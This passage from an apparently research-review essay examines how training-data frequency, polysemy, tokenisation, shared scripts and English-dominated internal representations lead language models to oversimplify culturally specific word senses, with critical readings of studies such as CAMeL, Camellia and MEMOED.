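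These thresholds shouldn't be applied directly to word senses, because a model has to learn an invented person's birthplace in isolation but can work out part of a rare sense from related words. Learning from ordinary text also looks less abrupt. *LMEnt* (2025) followed a one-billion-parameter model through pretraining and found that it recalled frequent facts better overall, but learned some facts that appeared only one to ten times in a stretch of training and forgot some that appeared more than a thousand times.

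The amount of other text in the training data also matters. *Hubble* (2025) inserted chosen passages into training sets of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens and found that models memorised the same passage less well when trained on the larger set. If this dilution effect applies to word senses, a model could learn a small language's meanings less well when developers add more English, even if the amount of text in the small language stays the same.

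### Tracing a model's cultural choices to its training text

Researchers can rarely afford to retrain a large model with different data to see what changes, so most evidence from full-sized models is correlational. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) gives this cost as the reason it can't make causal claims about frequency. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that a fact's frequency strongly predicts whether a model recalls it in many languages, but did not change any frequencies.

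The most detailed study of this kind about culture is also correlational. In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) studied OLMo-7B, whose training corpus, Dolma, anyone can search. They had the model complete English sentences about what a neighbour from one of 110 cultures probably likes to eat or is probably wearing. They collected 300 completions per culture for each topic and used another model to extract the items, which came to 2,370 different foods and 1,002 different kinds of clothing in total.

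Li and colleagues then developed a method called MEMOED to judge whether the model had learned to link an item with a culture from Dolma. A document counts as evidence for a link in either of two cases:

- It mentions the culture at least as often as all other cultures combined, and the item appears within 2,048 tokens of it, the most text that OLMo-7B processes at once.
- It mentions the culture at least half as often as the others combined, but less often than in the first case, and the item appears within two sentences of it.

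For each culture, the researchers divided the number of these documents by the number of all documents containing the item. They then looked for cultures whose figure was at least 2.6 standard deviations above the average (a z-score of 2.6) among the cultures for which the model had produced the item. Biryani passed this test for India, while roast turkey didn't pass it for any culture. The researchers used a simpler rule for items that the model produced for five cultures or fewer, because z-scores are unstable in such small groups.

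With this method, Li and colleagues traced about 46% of the foods and 26% of the clothing items to memorised links. They sorted most of the rest into three groups: generic items, which the model produced for at least half the cultures; items borrowed from another culture; and vaguer descriptions, such as "robe" for "kimono". To identify the vaguer descriptions, they had a version of OLMo define the memorised items and looked for matching words in the definitions.

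| Type of item | Example | Share of different items (food, clothing) | Average share of responses (food, clothing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised | miso soup for Japan | 46%, 26% | 4.1%, 0.8% |
| Generic | chicken, jeans | 4%, 11% | 79%, 91% |
| Borrowed | kimono for Korea | already counted as memorised | 11%, 4% |
| Vaguer description of a memorised item | robe | about 30%, 32% | 5%, 3% |

The 46% alone gives far too favourable an impression because it counts each food only once. The model repeated a few generic foods over and over, so memorised foods made up only about 4% of responses. That share also varied widely between cultures, and was 42% for Mexico but zero for Trinidad and Tobago. For clothing, 65 of the 110 cultures had no memorised items.

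Three of the four types were related to frequency. The correlations below are Spearman correlations, which compare rankings.

- **Memorised items:** cultures that appeared in more documents had more of them (0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing).
- **Generic items:** the more an item outnumbered the memorised ones in Dolma, the more cultures the model produced it for (0.52 and 0.55). Almost all the generic clothing items were at least a thousand times as frequent as the memorised ones.
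- **Borrowed items:** cultures with more documents about food or clothing had their items appear more often for other cultures (0.72 and 0.76). For food, cultures with fewer such documents also received more borrowed items (a correlation of −0.52).
- **Vaguer descriptions:** the number of these had almost no relation to how many memorised items a culture had (−0.03 and 0.17).

The method itself produces part of the first correlation. A culture that rarely appears in Dolma can't have many documents linking it to an item, so its items are less likely to pass the test even if the model did learn them there. Li and colleagues repeated the analysis on a newer version of the model and found similar or stronger correlations, but they used only ten cultures, chosen from those with the most and the fewest different items. Correlations tend to be higher when the middle of the range is missing.

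The label "borrowed" isn't always fair either. The method assigned the hijab to Iran, so it counted as borrowed when the model produced it for Saudi Arabia, Egypt or Indonesia, where many women wear one. Biryani counted as borrowed from India when the model produced it for a Pakistani neighbour. The method is designed to find cultures that stand out, so it works poorly for traditions that several cultures share. When 257 people born in eight of the countries said which items were typical of their culture, the method agreed with them better on clothing than on food.

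The study is also only indirect evidence about word senses. It tested which items a model names for a culture, in English, and none of its sentences required the model to interpret an ambiguous word. Writing "chicken" for a Yemeni neighbour's dinner resembles dominant-sense bias, because a common item has replaced a specific one. But a model could correctly interpret *saltah* as a Yemeni stew and still not name it when completing such a sentence.

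## Why do very common words also go wrong?

Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, found that seeing a word more often helps a model only up to a point, so scarcity does not explain every oversimplified reading. In Arabic, the models they tested did best on names that appear roughly a thousand to a hundred thousand times in a public web corpus. Accuracy fell for names that appear more than a million times.

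One such word is *makloube*, a dish of rice, meat and vegetables that the cook turns upside down to serve. The word is also the ordinary Arabic adjective for "flipped". Naous and Xu asked a model to extract the name of the dish from two short Arabic sentences. The sentences said that the writer's grandmother makes the best makloube and that each bite holds the warmth of her kitchen. The model answered "her kitchen", but it answered correctly when given the English version. When the researchers replaced makloube with lasagna, which has only one meaning in Arabic, the model answered correctly in both languages.

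### From CAMeL to CAMeL-2

*Having Beer after Prayer?* (Naous, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) introduced CAMeL, a collection of 20,368 Arab and Western entities (people's names, towns, dishes, drinks and so on) with 628 Arabic prompts adapted from Twitter posts. In much of the Arab world, going for a drink often means coffee or tea, but models suggested alcohol even when the prompt mentioned Islamic prayer.

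To measure such preferences, the researchers defined a Cultural Bias Score. They took a sentence that suits only an Arab entity, such as one about cooking an Arab lunch, and left a blank where the dish should be. They then paired each Arab dish in a sample with each Western one and checked which dish the model gave a higher probability of filling the blank. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the Western dish was more probable, averaged over many sentences. A model that uses the context well should score close to 0%, and one that chooses at random would score 50%. The models in the 2023 study averaged between 40% and 65%.

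Even models trained only on Arabic scored high, so the researchers looked at Arabic training text. They trained simple models, which only count sequences of up to four words, on six Arabic collections. The model trained on Arabic Wikipedia scored highest, mostly because many of the encyclopedia's articles are about Western subjects, while those trained on local news and tweets scored lowest. This is good evidence for the imbalance account, since such simple models can get their preferences only from the text.

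Naous and Xu then built CAMeL-2, which has 58,086 entities and 367 contexts, all in both Arabic and English. Of the contexts, 250 came from CAMeL and 117 were new, longer passages that mention the entity less directly. They used these for three tasks:

- **Filling a gap:** the model compares Arab and Western entities in a sentence that suits only the Arab ones, and the researchers calculate its Cultural Bias Score.
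- **Extraction:** the model reads a passage and copies out the dish, town or other entity it mentions, as in the makloube example.
- **Name recognition:** a smaller model, after extra training for the task, marks which words in a sentence are entities of a given type.

In the gap-filling task, models nearly always had lower bias scores in English than in Arabic, except on food and drink, where they did poorly in both languages. The table gives extraction accuracy for Llama 3.3 70B.

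| Type of entity | Arab, in Arabic | Western, in Arabic | Arab, in English | Western, in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 80.7% | 95.6% | 98.6% | 99.9% |
| Female names | 63.4% | 77.4% | 99.9% | 99.1% |
| Male names | 75.5% | 76.2% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Sports clubs | 68.6% | 79.0% | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| Food | 84.1% | 84.7% | 95.8% | 98.2% |
| Drinks | 82.7% | 78.2% | 99.1% | 97.7% |
| Authors | 92.6% | 90.3% | 99.0% | 99.2% |
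| Places of worship | 82.5% | 83.0% | 98.5% | 97.7% |

Llama's difficulty with locations seems to come from how Arab place names are used in Arabic text. General weakness in Arabic is hard to square with the results, because Llama extracted Western towns from the same Arabic passages very well. The Arab towns were not too obscure for it either, since it extracted them almost perfectly in English.

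Naous and Xu go too far in describing models as consistently better at recognising Western entities in Arabic. Llama had a large gap for only three of the eight entity types, and did slightly better on Arab drinks and authors than on Western ones. AceGPT v2 70B, a Llama model with further Arabic training, was nine percentage points better on Arab food than on Western food. But all three models with published extraction scores did have gaps for locations and female names. In name recognition, the older model XLM-R had an even wider gap for locations in Arabic, scoring 64 out of 100 on Arab ones and 91 on Western ones.

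These models all date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better. *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (2026) reports scores above 0.9 for OpenAI's GPT-5 on a test of Arabic cultural dialogue, compared with about 0.5 or less for three small models built for Arabic. But that test doesn't measure whether a model can separate the senses of a word, so GPT-5 could still get makloube wrong.

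### Names that are also ordinary words

Naous and Xu counted how often each entity's spelling appears in mC4, a public collection of web pages. Models did poorly on some entities that appear fewer than ten times, as the scarcity explanation predicts. Many of the entities that appear more than a million times were also ordinary Arabic words. *Matrouha*, for example, is a place name that also means "proposed", as in an issue proposed for discussion.

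One study tested whether models have more trouble extracting place names that are also ordinary words. It took the 100 most frequent place names in each Arab country and used a dictionary to check which had other meanings. Most models extracted about 90% of the names with no other meaning. For names that were also ordinary words, even the models with around 70 billion parameters barely reached 70%. Larger models did better on both kinds.

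The pattern also held across countries. Llama 3.3 did best on places in the Comoros, where the names mostly come from Comorian and have no other meaning in Arabic. Its accuracy was between 40% and 60% in countries where many places are named with ordinary Arabic words. It was close to 90% for every Western country, because a Western name spelled in Arabic letters rarely matches an Arabic word.

Some Western names are exceptions because their Arabic spellings also match other words. *Ben* matches words for "son of" and "ground coffee", and *Yvonne* can match the usual spelling of "iPhone". If competing meanings cause the errors, models should get these names wrong too. Naous and Xu mention these names but didn't test them separately.

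English also has names like this, but capital letters usually distinguish *Mark* from *mark*, and Arabic has no capitals. The researchers measured how unpredictable a name's grammatical role is, with zero meaning that the word always has the same role. The most frequent personal names scored 0.80 bits in Arabic and 0.10 in English. Removing the capitals raised the English figure only to 0.27, so even when neither language has capitals, Arabic names seem to serve as other words much more often than English names do.

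### Spellings shared with other languages

Persian, Urdu and Pashto also use the Arabic script, and a multilingual model usually trains on them alongside Arabic. If a Persian word and an Arab town are spelled the same, the model receives the same tokens for both and starts from the same embedding. Naous and Xu give the example of the Moroccan town of Ouazzane, whose name they say also means "weight" in Persian. Each time such a word appears in Persian text, training may adjust the shared embedding to suit the Persian meaning. When the model processes the town's name in Arabic text, it has to use the surrounding words to distinguish the two meanings.

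They found that accuracy on Arab entities fell as the same spellings became more frequent in other languages that use the script. The effect was clearest for places and food and weaker for people's names. This fits the explanation, because Persian and Urdu speakers use many of the same first names, so those spellings often have no competing meaning. But Persian and Urdu have also borrowed thousands of words from Arabic. A spelling that is common in Persian may also be an ordinary word in Arabic, so some of this effect could again come from polysemy within Arabic.

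Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of shared tokens more directly in *False Friends Are Not Foes*. They trained 24 small models from scratch, each on English and one other language, and controlled which tokens the two languages shared. In one version, the languages shared only the half of their common tokens whose meanings matched least. When English was paired with Arabic, Turkish, Chinese or Swahili, the two languages' embeddings of the most mismatched tokens ended up closer together than their embeddings of tokens with similar meanings that the model stored separately for each language. This didn't happen with Spanish or German. Sharing a token can therefore pull unrelated meanings together, at least when the languages are very different.

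However, giving each language its own tokens made the models worse. Kallini and colleagues trained the models in English to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them in the second language. In Arabic, the model with normal sharing scored 61%, the one that shared only mismatched tokens scored 49%, and the one with no sharing scored 33%, about what guessing would give. Shared tokens help a model apply to Arabic what it learned in English. Kallini and colleagues didn't pair Arabic with Persian or test word senses, so their results don't show how much Persian text harms a model's reading of *Ouazzane*.

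### Words stored as single tokens

A model's vocabulary contains a limited number of tokens, so the program that builds it typically gives frequent words their own token and splits rarer words into pieces. If *makloube* has its own token, the model receives that same token whether the word describes a flipped table or names the dish. The model then has only the context to distinguish the two meanings.

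Naous and Xu found that models did worse on place names stored as one token than on names split into several, especially when the name was also an ordinary word. On single-token names, models with medium-sized Arabic vocabularies did best, and those with very large ones did much worse. The problem was most obvious in ARBERT, a model trained only on Arabic. The researchers attribute the worse results with very large vocabularies to their having room to store more ambiguous words whole.

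The evidence that tokenization causes these errors is weaker than the evidence for polysemy. Splitting *makloube* into two tokens wouldn't separate its senses, because the model would receive the same two tokens for the dish and the adjective. Splitting should help mainly when only part of a name matches an ordinary word, since the rest of the name can then rule out the wrong reading. Single-token names also tend to be the most frequent ones, which are often ordinary words, so the number of tokens may partly reflect frequency. Models with different vocabularies also differ in size and training data, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of tokenization by comparing them.

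*Toward Responsible and Epistemically Grounded Multilingual LLMs for Computational Social Science* (2026) nevertheless repeats the claim that tokenisation contributes to the problem. Training the same model twice on the same text with different vocabularies could test this claim.

### Does this refute the imbalance account?

The results refute the idea that more examples of a spelling always help, but they are compatible with an explanation based on how often each sense appears. *Makloube* may appear millions of times in a model's training data, but nearly always meaning "flipped". In that case, the earlier argument about frequency predicts that the model will tend to interpret the word as "flipped".

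An invented example shows why the difference matters. Suppose the spelling appears two million times and 1% of those uses refer to the dish. That is still 20,000 uses, and models did well on names that appear that often. If the model misses this dish, a lack of examples is probably not the reason, and the 99-to-1 ratio is a better explanation. But if only one use in 100,000 refers to the dish, the model has seen it just 20 times, and scarcity alone might explain the error. Naous and Xu counted spellings, so their counts can't distinguish these cases. Their dictionary shows that a word has another meaning but not how often people use that meaning.

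The ratio can't fully explain the error either. The sentence about the grandmother makes the dish sense fairly obvious, especially when the question is about a dish. A model that still misses that sense must also be giving the context too little weight, as in the overshadowing experiments.

In *What are Foundation Models Cooking in the Post-Soviet World?*, Lavrouk, Naous and colleagues (2025) found some evidence that proportions matter more than counts. They asked Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2 72B, both from 2024, in Russian and Ukrainian which countries various dishes came from. For each dish, they searched mC4 for documents that mentioned both the dish and a country. The models did better on dishes that appeared more often with the right country, but they improved more steeply as the right country's share of these documents rose. Counts and shares have different scales, so comparing the two slopes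 is only a rough guide, but it suggests that many correct examples help less when there are also many misleading ones.

Polysemy was one reason dishes appeared with the wrong country. Another was badly extracted web pages, which were a major problem in Russian and Ukrainian but not in English. Lavrouk and colleagues also found cases where one meaning has two spellings, the opposite of the problem with makloube. About 41% of the dish names they found in Ukrainian text were in their Russian form. When a dish's Russian and Ukrainian names differed, models asked in Ukrainian about its origin did worst if the two names were about equally common. Counting only the Ukrainian spelling would make such a dish look rarer than it is.

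The choice of corpus adds more uncertainty. mC4 is a stand-in for the data used to train Llama, Qwen and the others, and the developers of these models may have filtered out many pages or added books and other sources. Li and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of food and clothing by searching OLMo-7B's own training data, but they also counted spellings rather than senses.

A better study would use an open model like OLMo and a set of ambiguous words such as *makloube*. Native speakers would label a random sample of each word's uses in the training data as the dish, the adjective, a word in another language, and so on. Multiplying each sense's share of the sample by the word's total count would estimate how often that sense appears in the data. Researchers could then compare words whose dish senses appear about equally often but make up different shares of their uses, and words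 whose dish senses have similar shares but different counts.

If accuracy rose with the number of times a word referred to the dish, scarcity would be the better explanation. If it rose with the share of the word's uses that referred to the dish, the imbalance account would still hold at the level of word senses. If models still did worse on single-token words when both the number and the share were equal, tokenisation would look more like a separate cause. If models often failed even where the dish was the word's main sense, researchers would need another explanation, perhaps in post-training.

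Başar and colleagues made a rough version of this comparison for *may* and *must*, using estimates from general English instead of a labelled count. In a separate test, the larger models trained on general text also preferred each verb's dominant sense. This work shows that the comparison is feasible, but results for two English verbs don't establish whether the same is true of names for Arabic dishes. Even a careful count would give only a correlation.

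### Do Asian languages show the same pattern?

*Camellia* (Naous, Savit and colleagues, 2025) extended the tests to nine Asian languages, with 19,530 entities and 2,173 contexts. It covered four models released in 2024 or 2025. In sentences that suited only a local entity, the share of pairs in which models preferred the Western one was usually 30% to 40%. That share was only slightly higher in sentences that suited either entity, so the cultural clues made little difference.

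In English, the scores rose to between 40% and 70%, the reverse of what happened with Arabic. Naous and colleagues suggest that the models were trained on too little English text about these Asian entities. The scoring method may also have contributed. When a name has several tokens, the original CAMeL score averages their probabilities, but Camellia multiplies them, which lowers the scores of longer names. In English, an Asian name is likely to take more tokens than a common Western one, while in an Asian script the Western name may take more. Multiplying would then raise the bias score in English and lower it in the Asian language.

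The team also compared how many tokens Llama and Qwen have for each script. Qwen has more tokens for Chinese, Japanese and Korean and was less biased in those languages, while Llama has more for Hindi, Marathi, Urdu and Vietnamese and was less biased there. This seems to conflict with the finding that very large Arabic vocabularies do harm, but the two results come from different tasks. A model with many tokens for a script has probably also trained on more text in it, and the extra text could matter more than the tokens.

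In extraction, most of the results were the opposite of those for Arabic. The table shows each model's score on local entities minus its score on Western ones, in percentage points, so a negative number means the model did better on Western entities.

| Language | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B | Aya Expanse 32B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | −1.3 | 0.4 | 2.8 | −1.4 |
| Japanese | 7.6 | 18.9 | 8.8 | 16.4 |
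| Korean | 9.7 | 16.5 | 13.9 | 7.9 |
| Vietnamese | −13.5 | −14.3 | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Urdu | −4.7 | −5.0 | 0.1 | 21.1 |
| Hindi | 10.1 | 3.6 | 11.5 | 6.8 |
| Malayalam | 13.2 | 4.2 | 10.9 | 9.0 |
| Marathi | 11.1 | 1.7 | 12.6 | 3.5 |
| Gujarati | 14.4 | 6.0 | 12.9 | 6.5 |

The polysemy explanation doesn't easily account for the Hindi results. Like Arabic, Hindi has no capital letters, and some of its names are also ordinary words, such as *Asha* ("hope"). Yet all four models did better on Indian entities than on Western ones. Perhaps fewer of the Hindi entities have a competing meaning, or perhaps the models have learned to handle the ambiguity. Camellia doesn't measure polysemy, so we can't tell which from its results.

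Llama and Qwen did worse on local entities in Urdu and Vietnamese, which both share a script with languages that have much more text online. Urdu shares most of its letters with Arabic and Persian, and Vietnamese uses the Latin alphabet. Competing spellings could be part of the reason. Another possible, simpler explanation for Vietnamese is that Western names often keep their original spelling, so the models already know them from English. But Aya and Gemma did at least as well on local entities in both languages, so a shared script doesn't always put local words at a disadvantage.

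## Do models read other languages' words through English?

Languages can interfere with each other even when their words look nothing alike. For example, a model may give French *cravate* a meaning that only English *tie* has. To make that mistake, the model must have connected the two words internally. Multilingual models make many such connections and mostly benefit from them. It is harder to tell whether these connections also shift the meanings of other languages' words towards English.

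### How languages come to share representations

A language model recalculates each token's embedding in a series of steps called layers, often several dozen, and predicts the next token from the final result. It runs every language through the same layers. Much of what helps to predict English text about dogs also helps with Spanish text about dogs, so training can lower the loss more easily by giving *dog* and *perro* similar embeddings than by having the model learn the same things about dogs separately in each language.

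Researchers often describe multilingual processing in three stages. The early layers convert the input into a form that several languages share, the middle layers work on that form, and the late layers convert it into the output language. In line with this, *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) reports that a sentence and its translation have more similar embeddings in the middle layers than in the first and last ones. *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (2026) studied NLLB-200, a model built for translation. In its embeddings, different concepts were on average 1.15 times as far apart as translations of the same concept. Removing the part of each embedding that marks its language increased this ratio to 2.46.

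Similar embeddings don't prove that the model uses them in the same way. *When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it does by intervening in EuroLLM-1.7B, a small European model. Suppose the model is translating the Estonian word for "skirt" into French. Partway through, the researchers replace its embedding of that word with an average embedding from translations of "mill" between other languages, such as Spanish to English and Polish to Russian. If the model then writes *moulin*, French for "mill", the average must carry the concept in a form the model can also use for French.

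Körner and colleagues ran this test on 256 pairs of nouns at 26 points in pretraining, with English, Russian and Chinese as the output languages. For most language pairs, the model produced the swapped-in concept at least as accurately as it did in ordinary translation, even early in training. Some of the apparent improvement came from the model using a different sense of an ambiguous word. This is unsurprising, since an average over several languages should favour the meanings their words share and would tend to lose those found in only one language.

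Sharing matters most for languages with little training text, because it lets a model apply what it learned from other languages. *Cross-Lingual Representation Alignment by Token-Level Optimal Transport in a Language-Agnostic Space* (2026) cites evidence that models do better in languages whose embeddings lie closer to those of the dominant language. Several teams have therefore tried to bring the embeddings closer together. The correlation may partly reflect the amount of training text, since more text could both bring embeddings closer and improve performance.

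Closeness could also erase real differences in meaning. Italian *impressionato* is a little more negative than English *impressed*, but, like the rare sense of *dorva*, the difference changes few predictions, so a model gains little by learning it and could treat the two words as more alike than speakers do. This could happen between any two languages. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes that shared representations also appear in models trained on balanced data, and in models trained on French, German, Arabic and Chinese without English. So sharing doesn't require imbalanced data, though imbalance may determine which language's distinctions the shared representations keep.

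*When Language Representations Interact* (2026) concludes that language models' representations of different languages are neither fully independent nor fully entangled, so a model could store a word's local meaning alongside the shared one.

### Reading the middle layers

To find out what a model is representing partway through, researchers often use a method called the logit lens. It takes an embedding from a middle layer and applies the step that the model normally applies only at the end:

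p = softmax(W h)

Here *h* is the embedding after a standard rescaling, *W* is the table of numbers that turns *h* into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. These probabilities show roughly which token the model would produce if it skipped the remaining layers.

*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler et al., 2024) made this approach well known. According to *OpenSeal* (2026), the study found that early layers show little sign of any language, middle layers favour English words, and late layers shift to the language the model has to write. *OpenSeal* found a similar English phase in the middle layers of its own models when they filled in missing Chinese words.

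Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, extended the method from single words to whole sentences. When Llama 3.1 70B continued a French sentence about a boat, the English words "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in its middle layers before it wrote *eau*, *lac* and *soleil*. Small grammatical words such as *du* and *le* mostly did not appear in English first. The researchers then had four models write 720 sentences and checked whether each word's English equivalent appeared in an earlier layer. In the Mandarin sentences, it did for 71% of words in Gemma 2 27B, 69% in Mixtral 8x22B, 55% in Llama 3.1 70B and 41% in Aya 23 35B.

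Mandarin gives the clearest evidence, because some Dutch, French and German words are spelled like their English equivalents and the lens can't show which language they belong to. Aya, which had the lowest figure of the four models, was trained on the most languages. That fits the imbalance account, but Schut and colleagues point out that it doesn't explain the gap between Mixtral and Llama in French and German, since both models were trained heavily on those languages. They suggest that smaller models may also rely more on English because they have less room for separate representations.

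In their other experiment, Schut and colleagues steered a model towards a topic by adding a direction to its embeddings while the model was writing. They calculated the direction by, for instance, subtracting the embedding of "hate" from that of "love". Directions calculated from English text generally worked better than those calculated from the language the model was writing in. The researchers take this as evidence that models choose their content words in English. But the English directions may instead be more precise because the models were trained on so much English. Körner and colleagues expected this when they used English as a strong baseline for their own swaps.

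Different methods also give different estimates of how English the middle layers are. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) applied several methods to the same embeddings, using up to 12 models and 27 languages. The plain logit lens gave the most weight to English. A "tuned" lens, which is first trained to convert each layer's embeddings into the form used by the last layer, gave more weight to the language of the task, but it may do so by predicting the final output too early. A third method didn't use output words, and instead matched each embedding to the language whose typical embeddings were most similar. It also found less English than the logit lens did, especially in moderately multilingual models such as Llama 3.1.

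An embedding can therefore resemble French overall and still yield an English word when the lens maps it to a token. The lens has to print some token, and a model trained mostly on English may have its best-developed tokens in English. If the lens prints "tie" for *cravate*, the embedding may still contain plenty of information about French neckties that the word "tie" doesn't show.

How much a model works through English seems to depend on its training. Bayazit and colleagues found that when models translated between two languages other than English, Llama 2 gave English words a high probability, Aya 23 a lower one, and Apertus 8B the lowest. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) found that Qwen 3 shifted towards English tokens in earlier layers than Swallow and CAT-Thinking did, two models adapted to Japanese.

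The English phase can also be brief. In tests that went from English to Norwegian Nynorsk, *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) found that English grammatical words held 1% of the probability at layer 16, 47% at layer 22 and 3% by layer 33. When the target was Russian, Cyrillic letters stayed at or below 10% until layer 23 and reached 97% by layer 33. Swapping embeddings between runs gave similar timing. Some of the English may have appeared because the tests started from English, and its presence for a few layers doesn't show that the model lost a Norwegian meaning. None of these studies checked whether the middle layers preserved a word's culturally specific sense.

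### Emotion words in multilingual models

In an earlier study, *Multilingual Language Models are not Multicultural*, Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2023) came closer to that question by testing whether emotion words take on a more English pattern in a multilingual model. They compared these words in XLM-RoBERTa, an encoder trained on many languages, and in four encoders of the same size, each trained mainly on English, Spanish, Chinese or Japanese.

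Two models' embeddings can't be compared number by number, because each model arranges its numbers in its own way. Havaldar and colleagues compared distances instead. For each of 271 emotions, they embedded phrases such as "I feel joy" and "I am joyful" and took the average. They then measured how far joy was from anger, sadness and all the other emotions in English, did the same in Spanish, and calculated the correlation between the two lists of distances:

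r(joy) = correlation between [d(joy, anger), d(joy, sadness), …] in English and the same list in Spanish

If joy is close to the same emotions in both languages, the correlation is near 1. The table shows averages over all 271 emotions.

| Language | Similarity to English, single-language models | Similarity to English, multilingual model | Similarity between single-language and multilingual model |
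|---|---|---|---|
| English | – | – | 0.76 |
| Spanish | 0.22 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Chinese | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Japanese | 0.06 | 0.49 | 0.33 |

All three languages were much more similar to English inside the multilingual model. The last column suggests that they moved toward English more than English moved toward them, because English emotion words kept most of their pattern between models while those in the other languages changed a great deal. Havaldar and colleagues conclude that multilingual training anchors emotion words to English.

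The same column also weakens that conclusion. Spanish in one model and Spanish in another had a similarity of only 0.32, not much above the 0.22 between Spanish and English. Much of the apparent distance between languages may therefore come from differences between the models. The four single-language encoders were trained with different methods and on different kinds of text, from books and news in English to encyclopedias in Chinese. Comparing two separately trained Spanish models would show how much similarity to expect when the language is the same.

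The single-language figures also depend on how distance is measured. When the researchers used the angle between embeddings, all three became negative (−0.22, −0.22 and −0.05), while the multilingual figures hardly changed. The rise towards English is therefore robust, but its size is uncertain because it is measured from the single-language figures. Some of the rise may reflect real similarity, since people in different countries feel many of the same emotions.

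Translation causes another problem. The researchers machine-translated a list of 271 emotions from English, which left only 247 distinct ones in Spanish, 210 in Chinese and 246 in Japanese. Where two English words became one Chinese word, the distinction was lost before any model was tested. This can't explain the rise, since both kinds of model received the same phrases. But a list that starts in English leaves out emotions that only Chinese or Japanese has a word for, and a model would be most likely to oversimplify those.

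Havaldar and colleagues also tested a version of XLM-RoBERTa trained to give a sentence and its translation the same embedding. It kept more of the original pattern in English (0.48) than in Japanese (0.33), Spanish (0.28) or Chinese (0.10). This type of training directly rewards a model for ignoring differences between translations, which is useful for finding matching documents but harmful when those differences matter.

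They looked for a difference that psychologists have documented: Americans express pride more openly than Japanese people do, while shame is more acceptable in Japan. As expected, English "proud" was slightly more positive in the embeddings than its Japanese counterpart and "ashamed" was slightly more negative, but pride was not more intense in English. The team also compared the probabilities that OpenAI's GPT-3 assigned to sentences such as "I feel proud" and "I feel embarrassed" in six situations, and found no consistent pattern.

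GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also answered 19 questions about feelings, and two volunteers per language rated the answers. The Chinese and Japanese answers seemed less appropriate than the models' English answers to prompts that said "You live in China" or "You live in Japan". The models apparently contained more information about these cultures than they used when prompted only in the language. However, one of the published failures may be due to the translation. Asked in Japanese about confronting a friend at the friend's home, GPT-4 answered that it would be fun and exciting. The translated question used *taiketsu*, which suggests a contest or showdown, so GPT-4 may have interpreted the Japanese correctly.

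### What changes when a model learns a second language?

Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Double Trouble*, used controls that Havaldar and colleagues lacked. They trained 40 small models from scratch, each with 310 million parameters and the same design, vocabulary and data source. They trained some only on English and the others on equal parts English and one of eight other languages: Chinese, French, Persian, Dutch, Ukrainian, Bulgarian, Indonesian or German.

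The researchers asked whether the second language changed how models represent English words. In their example, a model also trained on another language might place "wedding dress" closer to red and further from white. To compare two models, they rotated one model's embeddings until 3,000 common English words lined up as closely as possible with the same words in the other model. They then measured where 1,000 other English concepts fell along 50 contrasts, such as red versus white or individualism versus collectivism. They defined the models' disagreement on each contrast as the average difference in the concepts' positions.

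Two English-only models also disagree somewhat if their training starts from different random numbers. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore subtracted that ordinary disagreement:

Δ = disagreement(English-only, bilingual) − average disagreement(English-only, English-only)

A value of zero would mean the second language made no difference beyond chance. The table gives the median over the eight languages.

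| What the two models had in common | Same English documents | Different English documents |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of English | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Total amount of training | 0.53 | 0.32 |

The bilingual models differed from the English-only ones by more than chance variation in all four comparisons, and most in the middle layers. The difference beyond chance averaged only 0.014 in the starting embeddings, compared with 0.386 after the model had processed the words. The same English concept could move in opposite directions depending on the second language.

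No comparison could hold both the amount of English and the total training constant, because the bilingual model always had an extra language to learn. Adding the same quantity of computer code instead of a second language would help to show how much of the effect comes from language. The effect also looks smaller when measured by each concept's 25 nearest neighbours. On that measure, the extra disagreement was 0.015 after processing, compared with 0.029 in the starting embeddings. Concepts may have shifted along the chosen contrasts while mostly keeping the same neighbours.

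This is still the best evidence that learning one language changes how a model represents another's words, since the researchers controlled the training data. It doesn't show that imbalance anchors other languages to English, because the bilingual models trained on equal amounts of both languages and the main test measured changes in English. The researchers also didn't check whether the shifts matched what speakers of the second language associate with the words, or whether the shifts changed what the models wrote. Repeating the experiment with 50%, 75% and 95% English, and measuring the other language's words, would test the effect of imbalance much more directly.

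### *Mwana* and *malamu*

Lingala, a Bantu language of Central Africa with little digital text, shows what such a loss might look like. *Mwana* can mean a child, a younger relative, a young person or a dependant. *Malamu* means "good" and also covers kindness and proper behaviour towards others. Litvinova and Dekhnich (2025) argue in *Revealing Cultural Meaning with Trilingual Embeddings* that language models reduce these words to "child" and "good".

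As an independent reference, they built word embeddings from Lingala newspapers, religious texts, radio transcripts and social media, and aligned them with Russian and French embeddings. They used French as the link to avoid passing the meanings through English. *Mwana* fell between the Russian words for child, boy, girl, son and daughter, matching none of them exactly. The words closest to *malamu* were mostly about good character and getting along with people.

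The claim about language models has much less evidence. Litvinova and Dekhnich describe what "most models" answer without naming any or counting their answers, and they say the examples don't establish a systematic bias. "Child" is also a reasonable reply to someone who asks in English what *mwana* means. A better test would be to ask a model to interpret a Lingala sentence in which a speaker calls an adult *mwana*.

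*Metrics for Cultural Semantic Integrity in LLMs* (2026) tried to measure how much meaning is lost in Lingala by having GPT-4o-mini translate 483 Lingala texts into English and back. The average similarity between the original and the result was 0.33, compared with 0.92 for 483 Russian texts. But the one "Lingala" result the paper prints is in Spanish. If that happened often, the low score mainly reflects GPT-4o-mini's failure to write Lingala rather than meaning lost by going through English.

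### Words that look the same in two languages

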